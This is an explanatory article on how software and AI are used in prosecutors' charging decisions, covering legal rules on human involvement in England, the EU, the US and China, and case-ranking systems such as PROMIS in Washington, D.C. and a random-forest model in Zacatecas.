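# Software and automation in prosecutors' charging decisions

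## How a charging decision is made and where a prosecutor can say no

A charging decision settles whether the state will prosecute a person, for which offence, and whether it will offer an alternative to trial. In most countries, the decision belongs to a public prosecutor, a state lawyer who receives the results of a police investigation. The prosecutor usually has some freedom, called prosecutorial discretion, to bring charges, bring fewer or lesser charges, decline to prosecute (a declination), or send the suspect to a programme or give a warning instead (diversion).

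Prosecutors' offices have kept case records in databases for decades. Some offices in China, the Americas and Europe now also use software that sorts incoming cases, checks evidence, names an offence, scores a suspect's risk of reoffending or proposes a sentence. How much such a tool can affect a case depends on the step at which an office uses it.

### One theft case from file to charge

Suppose police in an English town suspect a 24-year-old man of stealing from his former employer, a building firm. They think he entered the storeroom at night with a key he never returned and took power tools worth £900. He says the foreman had lent him the tools. This example is set in England because the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most cases in England and Wales, publishes its procedure in detail.

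The police charge many thefts without first sending them to a prosecutor. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging, sixth edition* (2020), in force until 17 November 2026, the police charged many minor offences themselves. The service's *DG6 Desktop Guide*, a short version for daily use, lists shop theft among those offences, provided a magistrates' court could deal with it. The police could charge other thefts only if they expected a guilty plea. The storeroom suspect denies the offence, so his case goes to a prosecutor.

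At intake, the file arrives and is sorted. It should contain a summary of the facts, statements from the main witnesses, the security footage, a summary of the suspect's interview, his previous convictions, and anything that could undermine the prosecution or help the defence. The police must also give their reasons for seeking a charge. An incomplete file can go straight back to them. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) keeps two kinds of submission: red, for a suspect in custody whom the police want to keep there, and green, for everyone else. The storeroom suspect is at home on bail, so his file is green.

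The prosecutor next checks the evidence. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Code for Crown Prosecutors*, there must be a "realistic prospect of conviction", which means that a reasonable court, properly directed, is more likely than not to convict. This is a lower standard than the court's own, since a court may convict only if it is sure of guilt. The prosecutor considers whether a court would admit the footage, whether it is reliable, whether the witnesses are credible, and what other material might exist. The obvious gap in this case is whether anyone has spoken to the foreman. Theft in English law requires dishonesty and an intention to keep the property for good, so the case would end if the property really was lent. The prosecutor can send the police an action plan asking for the foreman's statement. If the evidence still falls short, the case must stop, however serious the allegation.

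The prosecutor has to test the evidence against each charge separately, so choosing the offence overlaps with checking the evidence. Taking the tools is theft, while entering the storeroom as a trespasser to take them is burglary, a more serious charge that requires proof that he had no right to be inside. The charge should reflect how serious the conduct was and give the court adequate sentencing powers, but the prosecutor does not have to choose the most serious one available. The Code forbids adding charges, or choosing a more serious one, just to push a defendant into pleading guilty to fewer or less serious charges.

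The prosecutor then decides whether to charge or divert, based on whether the public interest requires a prosecution. The Code lists seven questions to consider, on the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is proportionate, and whether sources of information need protection. One factor can outweigh several others, and the weight of each varies with the case. The suspect's age may help him a little, since under the Code people are considered to be still maturing into their mid-twenties, but his use of the firm's own key does not help him. A formal warning with a condition, such as paying for the tools, might be enough, but this kind of out-of-court disposal can require a clear admission of guilt, and he has made none.

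A request for detention would arise only if the police wanted him held until trial, and in England a court would decide it. Prosecutors may also charge before the evidence is complete, under the Code's Threshold Test, though a case involving £900 of power tools would rarely qualify. The test is met only if all five conditions hold: reasonable grounds for suspicion, a realistic expectation of further evidence, a case serious enough to justify charging at once, substantial grounds to object to bail, and a public interest in charging.

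The suspect's lawyer may then offer a guilty plea to theft if the prosecutor drops the burglary charge. The prosecutor may accept only if the court can still pass a sentence that matches the seriousness of the offending, and never because the plea is convenient. English prosecutors bargain mostly over charges and the agreed version of the facts. Chinese prosecutors, and many American ones, also propose a penalty.

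The last step is signature and filing. The prosecutor records the decision and the reasons for it, and specifically confirms that they have considered material that might help the defence, including material nobody has yet examined. Under the sixth edition, the police then had to carry out the decision unless they appealed. The prosecutor must keep reviewing the case after charge and should stop it if it weakens.

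### Two legal traditions

The English Code states that prosecution has never followed automatically from sufficient evidence. Continental lawyers call this the principle of opportunity, and it produces the usual two-part test, in which prosecutors consider first whether there is enough evidence and then whether prosecution is in the public interest. New Zealand Police's *Charging decisions* prescribes the same two steps, and an officer cannot file a charge that fails the evidential step. Scottish prosecutors used to ask whether there was sufficient corroborated evidence and whether action was in the public interest. Since 22 June 2026, they must also find that a conviction is more likely than not, which brings their test closer to the English wording, according to COPFS's *Revised Prosecution Code published* (2026).

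Other systems start from a duty to prosecute, known as the principle of legality. Italy's constitution obliges the public prosecutor to bring criminal proceedings. Germany's code of criminal procedure requires prosecutors to act on every prosecutable offence for which there are sufficient factual indications. The duty is meant to ensure equal treatment by preventing prosecutors from favouring friends or pursuing enemies. In practice, German prosecutors drop many minor cases under exceptions in the same code, some in return for a payment, so the two traditions are more alike than their principles suggest.

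Whether the law requires prosecution affects how much of a charging decision software could cover. Where prosecution is a duty, most of the formal decision is a finding about evidence and legal categories, so a program that predicted that finding well would cover most of what the statute requires. An English or American prosecutor with the same prediction would still have to decide whether the person should be prosecuted at all.

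### The Chinese procuratorate

China's procuratorates approve arrests, prosecute, and supervise the police and the courts. The police may hold a theft suspect for a limited time on their own authority, but then they must ask the procuratorate to approve an arrest, which in China means detention that can last through investigation and trial. The procuratorate therefore decides both custody and, later, the charge, whereas in England a court decides custody. When the police finish investigating, they send the procuratorate the file for "review for prosecution", and the prosecutor can return it up to twice for more evidence.

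Review ends in prosecution or one of several forms of non-prosecution, the Chinese term for declination. Prosecutors must drop a case if there was no crime, if the law bars proceedings, or if the evidence is still insufficient after further investigation. They may drop a case if the offence is minor and needs no criminal punishment. If the suspect is under 18 and the offence is likely to bring a year in prison or less, they can also suspend the case on conditions. The suspect then spends six months to a year under supervision, after which the prosecutor drops the case if the suspect has met the conditions.

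The scale is very large. Ying (2026), in *最高人民检察院工作报告*, the annual work report of the Supreme People's Procuratorate to the national legislature, gave these figures for 2025:

| Decision in 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Arrest approved | 664,000 |
| Arrest not approved | 326,000 |
| Prosecuted | 1,404,000 |
| of these, for theft | 176,958 |
| Not prosecuted | 347,000 |

Prosecutors turned down about a third of the arrests they ruled on and declined to prosecute about one suspect in five, so their review is more than a formality. People who are not prosecuted often still face consequences: prosecutors recommended administrative penalties for 141,000 of them. Among all suspects, 84.8% admitted guilt and accepted punishment at the procuratorate stage, which makes the prosecutor's proposed sentence central to most cases.

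Individual prosecutors work inside a chain of command. Higher procuratorates lead lower ones, and within each office the chief procurator decides major matters and can delegate others, including the authority to sign legal documents. The Communist Party leads the whole system. Ying described its leadership of procuratorial work as "absolute" and reported that the Supreme People's Procuratorate's Party group had taken 28 major matters to the central leadership during the year. Higher procuratorates also scored local offices on performance indicators and ranked them on their case data until October 2024, when the Supreme People's Procuratorate abolished both practices.

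### Declination and refusal

*The Federal Prosecutor* (Jackson, 1940) is the classic account of what this power can do to people. In it, Robert Jackson, then Attorney General of the United States, told the country's federal prosecutors that they had more control over life, liberty and reputation than anyone else in America. He argued that the Justice Department would have needed more than ten times its staff even to pretend to reach every probable violation of federal law, so prosecutors must pick their cases and can therefore pick their defendants. With so many crimes in the statute books, a prosecutor who starts from a disliked person stands a fair chance of finding at least a technical offence.

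American courts have largely left charging decisions to prosecutors. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), Paul Hayes faced two to ten years in Kentucky for passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty, and warned that he would otherwise seek an indictment under the state's habitual offender law, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, went to trial and got life. The Supreme Court upheld the result by five votes to four. It held that a prosecutor who has probable cause generally has full discretion over whether to prosecute and what to charge, but may not select defendants on grounds such as race or religion.

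The same freedom lets a prosecutor decline to charge, and that decision gets less scrutiny than a charge does. A charge goes before a judge, where a weak one fails in public, while a decision not to charge usually ends the matter inside the prosecutor's office. In England a police inspector can appeal to a more senior prosecutor, and a victim can ask for a review, but the CPS conducts both. American courts do not let a victim sue to force a prosecution. German victims can ask a court to order a charge if the prosecutor found the evidence too thin, but generally not if the prosecutor used discretion to drop a minor case. In China the police can seek reconsideration, but in 2025 this changed the outcome for only 159 people. Ying did not give the number of requests, so the figure may mean that prosecutors rarely change their decisions or that police rarely ask them to.

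A case from the same report shows why a declination can matter. In 2009, police in Gansu province asked to arrest a suspect named Zhao for a robbery in which a mother and daughter died in their shop. Prosecutors refused to approve the arrest because they found contradictions in Zhao's confession and two bloodstains at the scene that matched neither Zhao nor the victims. In December 2024, a DNA match led police to two other people, and a court convicted both in February 2026. The case was chosen for a speech as a showcase, but the refusal depended on a prosecutor reading the file closely enough to doubt a confession.

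A prosecutor's ability to refuse a superior's instruction to bring or drop a case depends on the same arrangement, because a superior who wants a particular charge needs an official willing to sign it. Jackson accepted some central control to keep policy uniform, but thought that Washington should overrule a local prosecutor's judgment only in unusual cases. Several American federal prosecutors resigned in 2025 and 2026 rather than follow instructions they thought improper. Scotten, in an essay quoted in The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026), argues that Jackson's principles, where lawyers follow them, do more than departmental rules to produce prosecutors who do the right thing. If that is correct, the safeguard depends on the people making the decisions, and it weakens at any step that no longer requires a person.

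A change in guidance can also shift the power to decline from prosecutors to police, without any software. Under the sixth edition of the English guidance, police who had enough evidence in a case reserved for prosecutors had to refer it to them, even if they thought a prosecution was not in the public interest. The Crown Prosecution Service's seventh edition lets an investigator close such a case without referring it. In the storeroom case, a detective could now decide that £900 of tools is not worth a prosecution, and no prosecutor would see the file.

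### Four levels of delegation

Software can take over part or all of a step, at one of four levels. At *inform*, software presents material and a person draws the conclusion. At *recommend*, it proposes an outcome, which takes effect only if a person adopts it. At *default*, its outcome stands unless a person steps in. At *decide*, no person is involved. The illustrations below apply these levels to the storeroom case. Many would be unlawful in England.

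| Step | Inform | Recommend | Default | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Lists missing documents | Suggests a priority | Priority stands unless a supervisor changes it | Returns the file unread |
| Evidence check | Finds the foreman's name in the interview | Rates conviction as unlikely | Case closes on a set date unless a prosecutor objects | Closes the case |
| Choice of offence | Sets out the elements of theft and burglary | Proposes theft | Theft stays on the charge sheet unless someone edits it | Fixes the charge |
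| Charge or divert | Shows outcomes in similar cases | Proposes a warning | Warning goes out unless a prosecutor stops it | Issues the warning |
| Detention | Shows missed court dates | Proposes bail | No request goes to court unless a prosecutor makes one | Sends or withholds the request |
| Plea or sentence | Shows the sentencing range | Proposes a penalty | Offer goes out unless a prosecutor changes it | Makes the offer |
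| Signature and filing | Flags empty fields | Drafts the charge for signature | Files at the deadline unless someone intervenes | Files with no signatory |

The level of automation is set for each step, so one system might inform the prosecutor at the evidence check and recommend an offence at the next. A wrong recommendation to charge is easier to catch than a wrongly closed case, because a defence lawyer and a judge may notice it later. When software wrongly closes the case, the building firm gets a letter and probably nobody reviews the decision.

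The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors' *Thematic study of the CCPE on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) surveyed prosecutors in 31 states, and most reported no general use of AI or only early development. Those who used AI mainly used it to transcribe, translate, anonymise documents or search the law. A few services, some of them in pilot schemes, used it to analyse evidence or predict case outcomes, with a person checking the results. The answers came from the prosecution services themselves and describe official use in a field that changes quickly.

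An office can move up the scale without choosing to. In an essay republished by Practice Source, Judge Schlegel imagines an American office where software reviews incoming cases overnight, flags a missing witness interview, rates the strength of each case and drafts the charges. Formally, each draft is a recommendation, since a prosecutor still has to approve it. Schlegel asks whether prosecutors with very heavy caseloads would feel free to overrule the software, and what supervisors would think of those who did so often. The scenario is invented and comes with no data, but it shows that an office would have to measure how often its prosecutors change the drafts and whether they read the file before they sign.

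## Which acts the law reserves for a human

In most of Europe and under American federal procedure, a prosecutor's office cannot lawfully let software charge someone without human involvement. The rules are much vaguer about software that drafts a charge for a prosecutor to approve. They are also less clear about automated decisions to drop a case than about automated charges.

### The European ban on fully automated decisions

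The main European rule comes from the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, a data-protection law covering police, prosecutors and other criminal justice bodies in the European Union. Its Article 11, in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on the person the data describes or significantly affect that person. A statute can authorise exceptions, but it must give the person at least the right to human intervention.

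A charge has an adverse legal effect, so software could not bring one at the *decide* level unless a statute allowed it. Software that informs or recommends is outside the ban as long as a person really makes the decision, but the word "solely" is hard to interpret. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a very similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. If courts applied that reading to criminal justice, an office whose prosecutors nearly always followed a score could break the rule even though a person signed every decision.

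Britain kept its own version of the EU rule after Brexit. The ICO, the British data regulator, says in its guidance *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* that an office may not take a significant decision by solely automated means unless the law requires or authorises it. The ICO is reviewing that guidance because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law. The Act allows more automated decisions, with safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

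Decisions to drop a case fit these rules badly. If software closed the storeroom case on its own, the suspect would benefit and have no reason to complain. The victim is a building firm, and data-protection law protects only individuals, so possibly nobody could invoke the ban. The victim of an assault would have a better argument, because the file would contain their personal data and the closure could significantly affect them.

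### How the EU AI Act classifies prosecutors' tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tools themselves. It bans a few uses and labels others high-risk. Suppliers and users of high-risk tools must meet requirements such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties for criminal justice tools to 2 December 2027. Tools already in use by then can have longer to comply, but the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

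The Act bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. This ban will rarely affect a charging decision, because a prosecutor's file normally contains evidence about a particular act. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool that scores detained young suspects on their likelihood of reoffending. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk but lawful, since verifiable facts already link the suspects to a crime.

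Prosecutors' tools can fall under both law enforcement and the administration of justice in the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify public prosecutors as law enforcement authorities when they investigate or prosecute. Authorities that form part of the judicial system in criminal matters fall under both headings.

Whether charging software is high-risk could depend on which heading it falls under. The law enforcement heading lists five uses: predicting who will become a victim, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation or prosecution. It does not list choosing an offence or drafting a charge. The administration of justice heading covers tools that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular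 case, which is a fair description of charge prediction.

The same program might be high-risk in Italy, where prosecutors belong to the judiciary, but not in a country where they do not. Its status is uncertain even in Italy, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 describe applying the law as something an authority does "in the course of adjudication", and a prosecutor choosing a charge is not adjudicating. The guidelines would not bind the courts even in final form.

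The draft's examples are more useful for individual steps. Several concern courts, but prosecutors' offices use similar tools.

| What the tool does | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Scores a detained suspect's risk of reoffending | High-risk |
| Helps assess whether a witness is credible | High-risk |
| Drafts a judicial decision from the case file | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit the case |
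| Checks a finished draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence, or searches it | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes hearings or anonymises decisions | Not high-risk |

The exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, and checks on work that a person has already finished. They never apply to a tool that profiles individuals. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that having a person review the output does not change a tool's high-risk classification, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with that classification.

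Under Article 14 of the Act, suppliers must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard or reverse its results. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum time per case or list what a reviewer must read.

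### What European prosecution services allow

National law adds little. In its 2025 survey, the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors concluded that prosecutors' use of AI "remains an under-regulated area". Most replies described no legislation specific to it, only general data-protection law, the AI Act and professional ethics. A few prosecution services have set their own limits, which differ from one another.

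| Country | Limit | Use reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The constitution requires humans to make prosecutorial decisions | None by prosecutors; police must record their use in the case file |
| Slovenia | A prosecutor must take the final decision where it interferes with a person's or company's rights | None officially; the justice ministry was developing an assistant |
| Finland | Service guidance bars AI from drafting official decisions | Individual experiments |
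| Denmark | Prosecutors may not use AI to make decisions or to make them more consistent | General tools, which prosecutors may use even to predict outcomes |
| Latvia | Prosecutors may not rely on AI alone, and must tell the court and the defence when they use it | Research and translation; a tool for consistent decisions in petty crime was in development |
| France | A prosecutor must verify and approve each prediction | Trials of outcome prediction in routine cases |

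Finland's limit applies earliest in the process, because a Finnish prosecutor has to write the decision. The Slovenian statute reserves only the final decision, so a Slovenian prosecutor could apparently sign a machine's draft. But that statute protects companies as well as people, so the building firm would at least have an argument in Slovenia if software closed its case.

Denmark and Latvia take opposite positions on consistency. The Latvian tool is meant for offences such as minor theft, where prosecutors already follow standard protocols. Prosecutors often have discretion to drop these cases, so a tool that makes their decisions more uniform could lead to fewer unusual but justified declinations.

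The French trials use common offences with similar facts, such as traffic offences, where the prosecutor seldom needs to consider the driver's intent. French prosecutors have also tested on closed files whether software can write requests for searches and wiretaps, and reported considerable time savings. Few services mentioned telling the defence that they use software. Luxembourg's prosecutors use Microsoft's Copilot to word and analyse documents, and do not inform the court or the defendant's lawyers.

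### Signatures, grand juries and guidance in the Americas

American federal law reserves the formal act of charging for a human. Under Rule 7 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the document that charges a serious crime "must be signed by an attorney for the government". The Fifth Amendment also requires a grand jury to approve most federal felony charges. A grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must agree. The states do not have to use grand juries, and many let prosecutors file felony charges without one.

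The signature requirement lets the prosecutor veto an indictment. In *United States v. Cox* (1965), a Mississippi grand jury wanted to indict two Black men for perjury over their testimony in a civil rights case. The local United States attorney, on instructions from Washington, refused to sign, and a judge held the attorney in contempt. A divided appeals court reversed the order, holding that a court could not compel the attorney to sign.

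The signature and grand jury requirements do not govern how a charge is drafted. A prosecutor can sign a charge that software wrote, and the grand jury mostly hears what the prosecutor chooses to present. Neither requirement applies when an office declines a case at the outset, because the office files nothing.

A Virginia statute of 2025 requires the responsible official to make decisions on prosecution, detention and sentencing, and forbids making them without human involvement. It does not define how much involvement is enough. California's race-blind charging law instead controls what prosecutors see before they first decide whether to charge. Such state rules may not last. According to Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice*, a White House policy framework released in March 2026 calls for federal policy that overrides state AI laws.

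The NCSC's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) gives guidance for American courts but does not cover prosecutors. It says AI should never be the "final arbiter" of a court decision. High-risk uses need a human "in the loop", but minimal-risk uses need only a human "on the loop", who monitors the process and its results. The first resembles the *recommend* level and the second the *default* level.

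The most detailed American advice is the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a voluntary framework from a task force led by a former chief justice of Texas. Under the framework, an agency first screens a tool for prohibited uses, which include deciding on someone's liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review". A tool at the *default* level could pass that test because a person could step in, even if nobody ever did.

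The agency then rates the tool's risks and benefits. Any tool that influences charging or plea decisions is likely to count as a substantial risk. The agency should generally avoid such a tool if its benefits are low, but if they are substantial, it can proceed with written approval from its head, independent testing, a pilot, and a full reassessment every year. Staff should record each time they reject the tool's output and why, and the agency should publish how often this happens. People affected should be able to learn how the agency used AI in their case and to challenge the result.

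The Council on Criminal Justice also defines meaningful human oversight, which most of the binding rules do not. Under its framework, the reviewer needs access to information, enough time, training, and authority to override the tool, and must document the review and be accountable for it. An office could check each requirement, although the framework sets no minimum review time.

The supporting material largely omits prosecutors. The appendix on sectors in the full version of the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) has separate advice for police, courts, corrections and community organisations, but not for prosecutors' offices. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces case studies on police report-writing, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI and the classification of prisoners, but none on prosecutors' work.

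*Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) gives prosecutors guidance from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a regional body based in Chile. Under the centre's principle, AI may "never fully automate or replace decisions explicitly assigned to prosecutors by law". Examples include charging, requesting restrictions on a suspect before trial, and negotiating alternatives to trial. Humans must also "review, evaluate, and critically correct" what the tools produce.

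The centre's risk categories are broader than the European ones. It treats tools as high-risk if they suggest charges, guide a decision to dismiss, or organise or summarise information for a prosecutor's theory of the case. The European Commission's draft does not class a tool that builds a timeline from the evidence as high-risk. The centre has good reason to be more cautious, because a prosecutor who reads only the summary will not notice what it left out, such as the suspect's claim that the foreman lent him the tools.

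Pizarro Zúñiga also points out that the law gives most decisions to close minor cases to prosecutors alone, yet administrative staff already make many of them. If software replaced those staff, a decision made without real involvement by a prosecutor could be legally invalid, and a suspect or victim could challenge it. Pizarro Zúñiga doubts that nominal oversight would solve the problem, since prosecutors with heavy caseloads may have no time to review the software's output and no technical means of examining how the software reached it.

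### China's rule for judges and formula for prosecutors

As of August 2025, China had no nationwide regulation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, part of an Oxford University survey. The main guidance is a 2022 opinion from the Supreme People's Court. In the English version the school quotes, AI "shall not make judicial decisions substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances. The decision-maker remains responsible for the outcome.

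This wording is stricter than Article 11 of the European directive, because it has no exception for decisions that a statute authorises. It also has much less legal force, because the opinion is policy guidance for courts and contains no penalties. A judge who misused AI would face only the general disciplinary rules. The opinion is not addressed to procuratorates, which are separate from the courts.

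The usual formula for prosecutors is that humans lead and machines assist. In 2025 no national regulation backed this formula, so it was closer to a slogan than a rule. It does not specify which acts a prosecutor must perform in person, or what happens to a case if the machine led. The binding limits come from ordinary criminal procedure and from each office's arrangements for who may decide and sign.

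Some official guidance does describe a human role. China's Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework, which is not specific to criminal justice, recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and have an effective window in which to intervene. An office could provide such a window even with a system at the *default* level. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that prosecutors are free to reject the penalties one sentencing tool suggests, but that training in AI is generally optional and varies by region. Some prosecutors may therefore not have learned when to distrust a suggestion.

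### A signature after twenty seconds

Suppose software drafts a theft charge in the storeroom case, and a prosecutor signs it after twenty seconds without opening the suspect's interview. The table applies each rule to these facts as if the prosecutor's office were subject to it.

| Rule | Would the signature be enough? |
|---|---|
| US Federal Rule 7 | Yes, because a government lawyer signed |
| Slovenian statute | Probably, because a prosecutor took the final decision |
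| Article 11 of the EU directive | Uncertain; a court might find that the decision was in effect solely automated |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Uncertain; it depends on whether the tool is high-risk and on the reviewer's training and authority |
| Justice Studies Center principles | No, because nobody evaluated the draft |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | No, because the reviewer did not take enough time |

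The two clear refusals come from documents that are not legally binding. An office that wants more than a formal signature will have to set its own rules on which documents a prosecutor must open before approving a draft and how many drafts one person may approve in a day. Pizarro Zúñiga recommends keeping records of the input data, the model's version and recommendation, the human review and the final decision. A supervisor or defence lawyer could then check whether a review took only twenty seconds. The office should keep the same records when the software recommends dropping a case, since there may be no court hearing where anyone would ask for them.

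## Sorting incoming cases

Before a prosecutor has a decision to sign, someone has to choose which files to read. Rules about signatures don't cover this sorting, called case triage, which determines which cases get attention first, which go to a senior lawyer, and which wait. Some wait until a witness moves away or the limitation period (the legal deadline for prosecuting) runs out. The storeroom suspect is on bail and the theft injured nobody, so in a busy office his file could wait a long time.

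### Ranking by record in Washington, D.C.

Software has ranked prosecutors' cases for more than fifty years. In 1969, the US attorney in Washington, D.C., whose office also prosecutes the city's ordinary crime, wanted a better way to manage thousands of cases. A team used a federal grant to build PROMIS, the Prosecutor's Management Information System, which went into use in January 1971.

About 75 lawyers were then handling some 16,000 allegations a year. A prosecutor quoted in INSLAW's *Special Litigation (Major Violators) Unit* (1976) recalled that nobody looked at a case between the day the police brought it in and the trial. The office was losing over 40% of its cases this way, as files went missing or witnesses stopped coming after repeated postponements.

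In *The Prosecutor's Role in the Urban Court System*, Hamilton and Work (1973) called the automatic ranking of cases the "centerpiece" of PROMIS. Both had helped lead the project. They argued that a court has to give every case comparable importance, while a prosecutor can and should spend more time on some than on others.

PROMIS gave each case two scores, using a worksheet that a prosecutor filled in with the arresting officer. The crime score measured harm and ignored the legal name of the offence. INSLAW's *Uniform Case Evaluation and Rating* (1976) lists the points, including these:

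| Feature of the alleged crime | Points |
|---|---|
| Each person killed | 26 |
| Each person admitted to hospital | 7 |
| Each person treated and released | 4 |
| Defendant had a gun or a replica | 5 |
| Each person threatened with a visible weapon | 4 |
| Each building entered by force | 1 |
| Property worth $251 to $2,000 | 3 |

The storeroom case would score 3, all of it for the tools, because the suspect used a key.

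The defendant score gave 10 points for an arrest in the previous five years, 2.5 for using an alias, and additional points for a longer arrest record. It relied on arrests because the office seldom had conviction data at intake. An arrest that did not lead to a conviction could therefore raise the priority of a person's next case.

PROMIS ranked cases by the defendant score and used the crime score only to break ties. A petty theft by someone with a long arrest record would rank above a serious assault by someone with none. In INSLAW's sample list, a theft with a crime score of 2 ranks third because the defendant scored 18. A prosecutor could tick an "override" box to put a case at the top whatever its score, for example because the incident had serious racial overtones.

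Prosecutors used the ranking mainly after the charging decision. Five days before each trial date, PROMIS printed a ranked list of the misdemeanours (less serious offences) due in court. The head of a special unit of six to eight lawyers picked the most serious cases, and the unit interviewed the witnesses, made sure they would attend, and followed up on laboratory results. INSLAW also suggested considering the lowest-ranked defendants for diversion, and comparing the plea deals of defendants with similar scores.

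INSLAW reported a conviction rate 25% higher for the unit's cases than for others. The extra preparation may well have helped, but the unit chose its cases, so the comparison does not show how much the preparation helped. INSLAW, a research institute whose president had managed the PROMIS project, also had an interest in the project's success.

INSLAW's *Research Uses of PROMIS Data* (1977) analysed 5,700 felony arrests from 1973, using the number of days a prosecutor carried a case as a rough measure of effort. The likelihood of conviction had by far the most influence on effort, and the seriousness of the crime had about a tenth as much. The defendant's record mattered only because cases against repeat offenders were easier to prove. The PROMIS ratings "did not appear to be utilized extensively".

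Senior prosecutors objected that office policy was to put extra effort into repeat offenders. INSLAW thought the policy might not have reached the junior lawyers, who judged their own success by convictions. Their supervisors checked their work on court calendars that did not show how serious a defendant's record was. Prosecutors did not necessarily follow a ranking once it was installed. The scores could still have mattered in the special unit, which worked on misdemeanours, even if they did not matter in the felony cases that the study covered.

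### Ranking by ease of closure in Zacatecas

A newer system in the Mexican state of Zacatecas ranks cases by how soon they are likely to finish. A university team built it with the state prosecutor's office, whose head co-wrote the paper describing it, *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026). Each month the office opens an average of 1,831 cases, formally closes 746 and resolves 217 by alternative means such as settlement, so on these figures the backlog grows by almost 870.

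The system covers the early attention unit, which takes in complaints, resolves the simpler ones and passes others on. Every week, a model estimates each open case's chance of finishing within six months, and staff receive a list of the 300 cases with the highest chances. Staff can ignore the list, so it is at the *inform* level or, at most, the *recommend* level.

The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about a case. It uses records from the office's case-management system, such as how many events staff have logged recently, how long ago the last one was, and how many cases the assigned lawyer has. The team had data from 2014 to 2024 and tested the model on 2023 and 2024. For each test date, they trained it only on earlier records and then measured its precision, the share of its 300 cases that had finished six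 months later.

| How the 300 cases are chosen | Mean precision | Cases finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.735 | about 220 |
| Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model | 0.618 | about 185 |
| At random | 0.258 | about 77 |
| By past closure rates for the type of crime | 0.253 | about 76 |

Sobrino and colleagues round the top result to 0.74, which would be 222 cases. About 26% of all cases finish in time, so the model's list contains nearly three times as many such cases as a random list would. Ranking by type of crime was no better than chance.

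The model was good at predicting how files move through an office, but this has little to do with guilt or harm. The strongest predictor was how often a transfer between units had created a new entry for the case in the past year. The system does not hold the statements and other evidence in the paper file, so the model could not have used them.

A case counts as finished when it leaves the early attention unit, either because prosecutors can take no further action or because another unit takes over. The 222 successes therefore include an unknown number of cases that another unit still has to investigate. The method did much worse in the unit for cases without a known suspect, where it was only modestly better than ranking by past closure rates.

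The precision figure also doesn't measure whether the list is useful. The team tested the model on past cases, which finished without any list. If 222 cases would finish anyway, handling them first may achieve very little.

The team designed a randomized trial to find out. Each week for six weeks, the model would select the 600 cases most likely to finish. A random 300 would get priority, and the rest would go through the normal process. The team would follow all of the roughly 3,600 cases for six months and compare how many finished and how quickly. The January 2026 paper gives no results and describes the trial as planned in one place and ongoing in another.

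Even a positive result would not show whether serious cases ranked lower waited longer while prosecutors worked through the list, because both groups come from the cases most likely to finish. If prosecutors took that time from cases in the comparison group, the list would also look more effective than it was.

### Ten cases in three orders

An office that buys a ranking tool has to choose the tool's target, meaning what it ranks cases by. That choice sets the office's priorities, though it can look technical. Pizarro Zúñiga warns that AI can shift discretion to "less visible areas, such as data selection, parameterization, or coding", and classes case-prioritisation tools as high-risk.

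Ease of closure is an attractive target because every case-management system records when cases close. Seriousness and strength of evidence are two alternatives. The table ranks ten invented cases, including the storeroom theft, under each target, with 1 as the top priority.

| Case | Ease of closure | Seriousness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat by a neighbour; complainant has withdrawn | 1 | 7 | 10 |
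| Shop theft; suspect admits it | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Drink-driving; failed breath test | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Graffiti; clear camera footage | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Storeroom theft; foreman not yet interviewed | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Street assault, broken jaw; two witnesses | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Repeated domestic assault; victim afraid to testify | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Fraud on a pensioner; foreign bank records needed | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Rape; phone data not yet examined | 9 | 2 | 8 |
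| Death on a building site; expert report outstanding | 10 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose a prosecutor has time for three files this week. If the files are sorted by ease of closure, the prosecutor reads the threat, the shop theft and the drink-driving case, starting with the threat because that case is about to collapse. If they are sorted by seriousness, the prosecutor reads the death, the rape and the domestic assault, none of which would make the top three under either of the other targets. The storeroom case doesn't make the top three under any of the targets.

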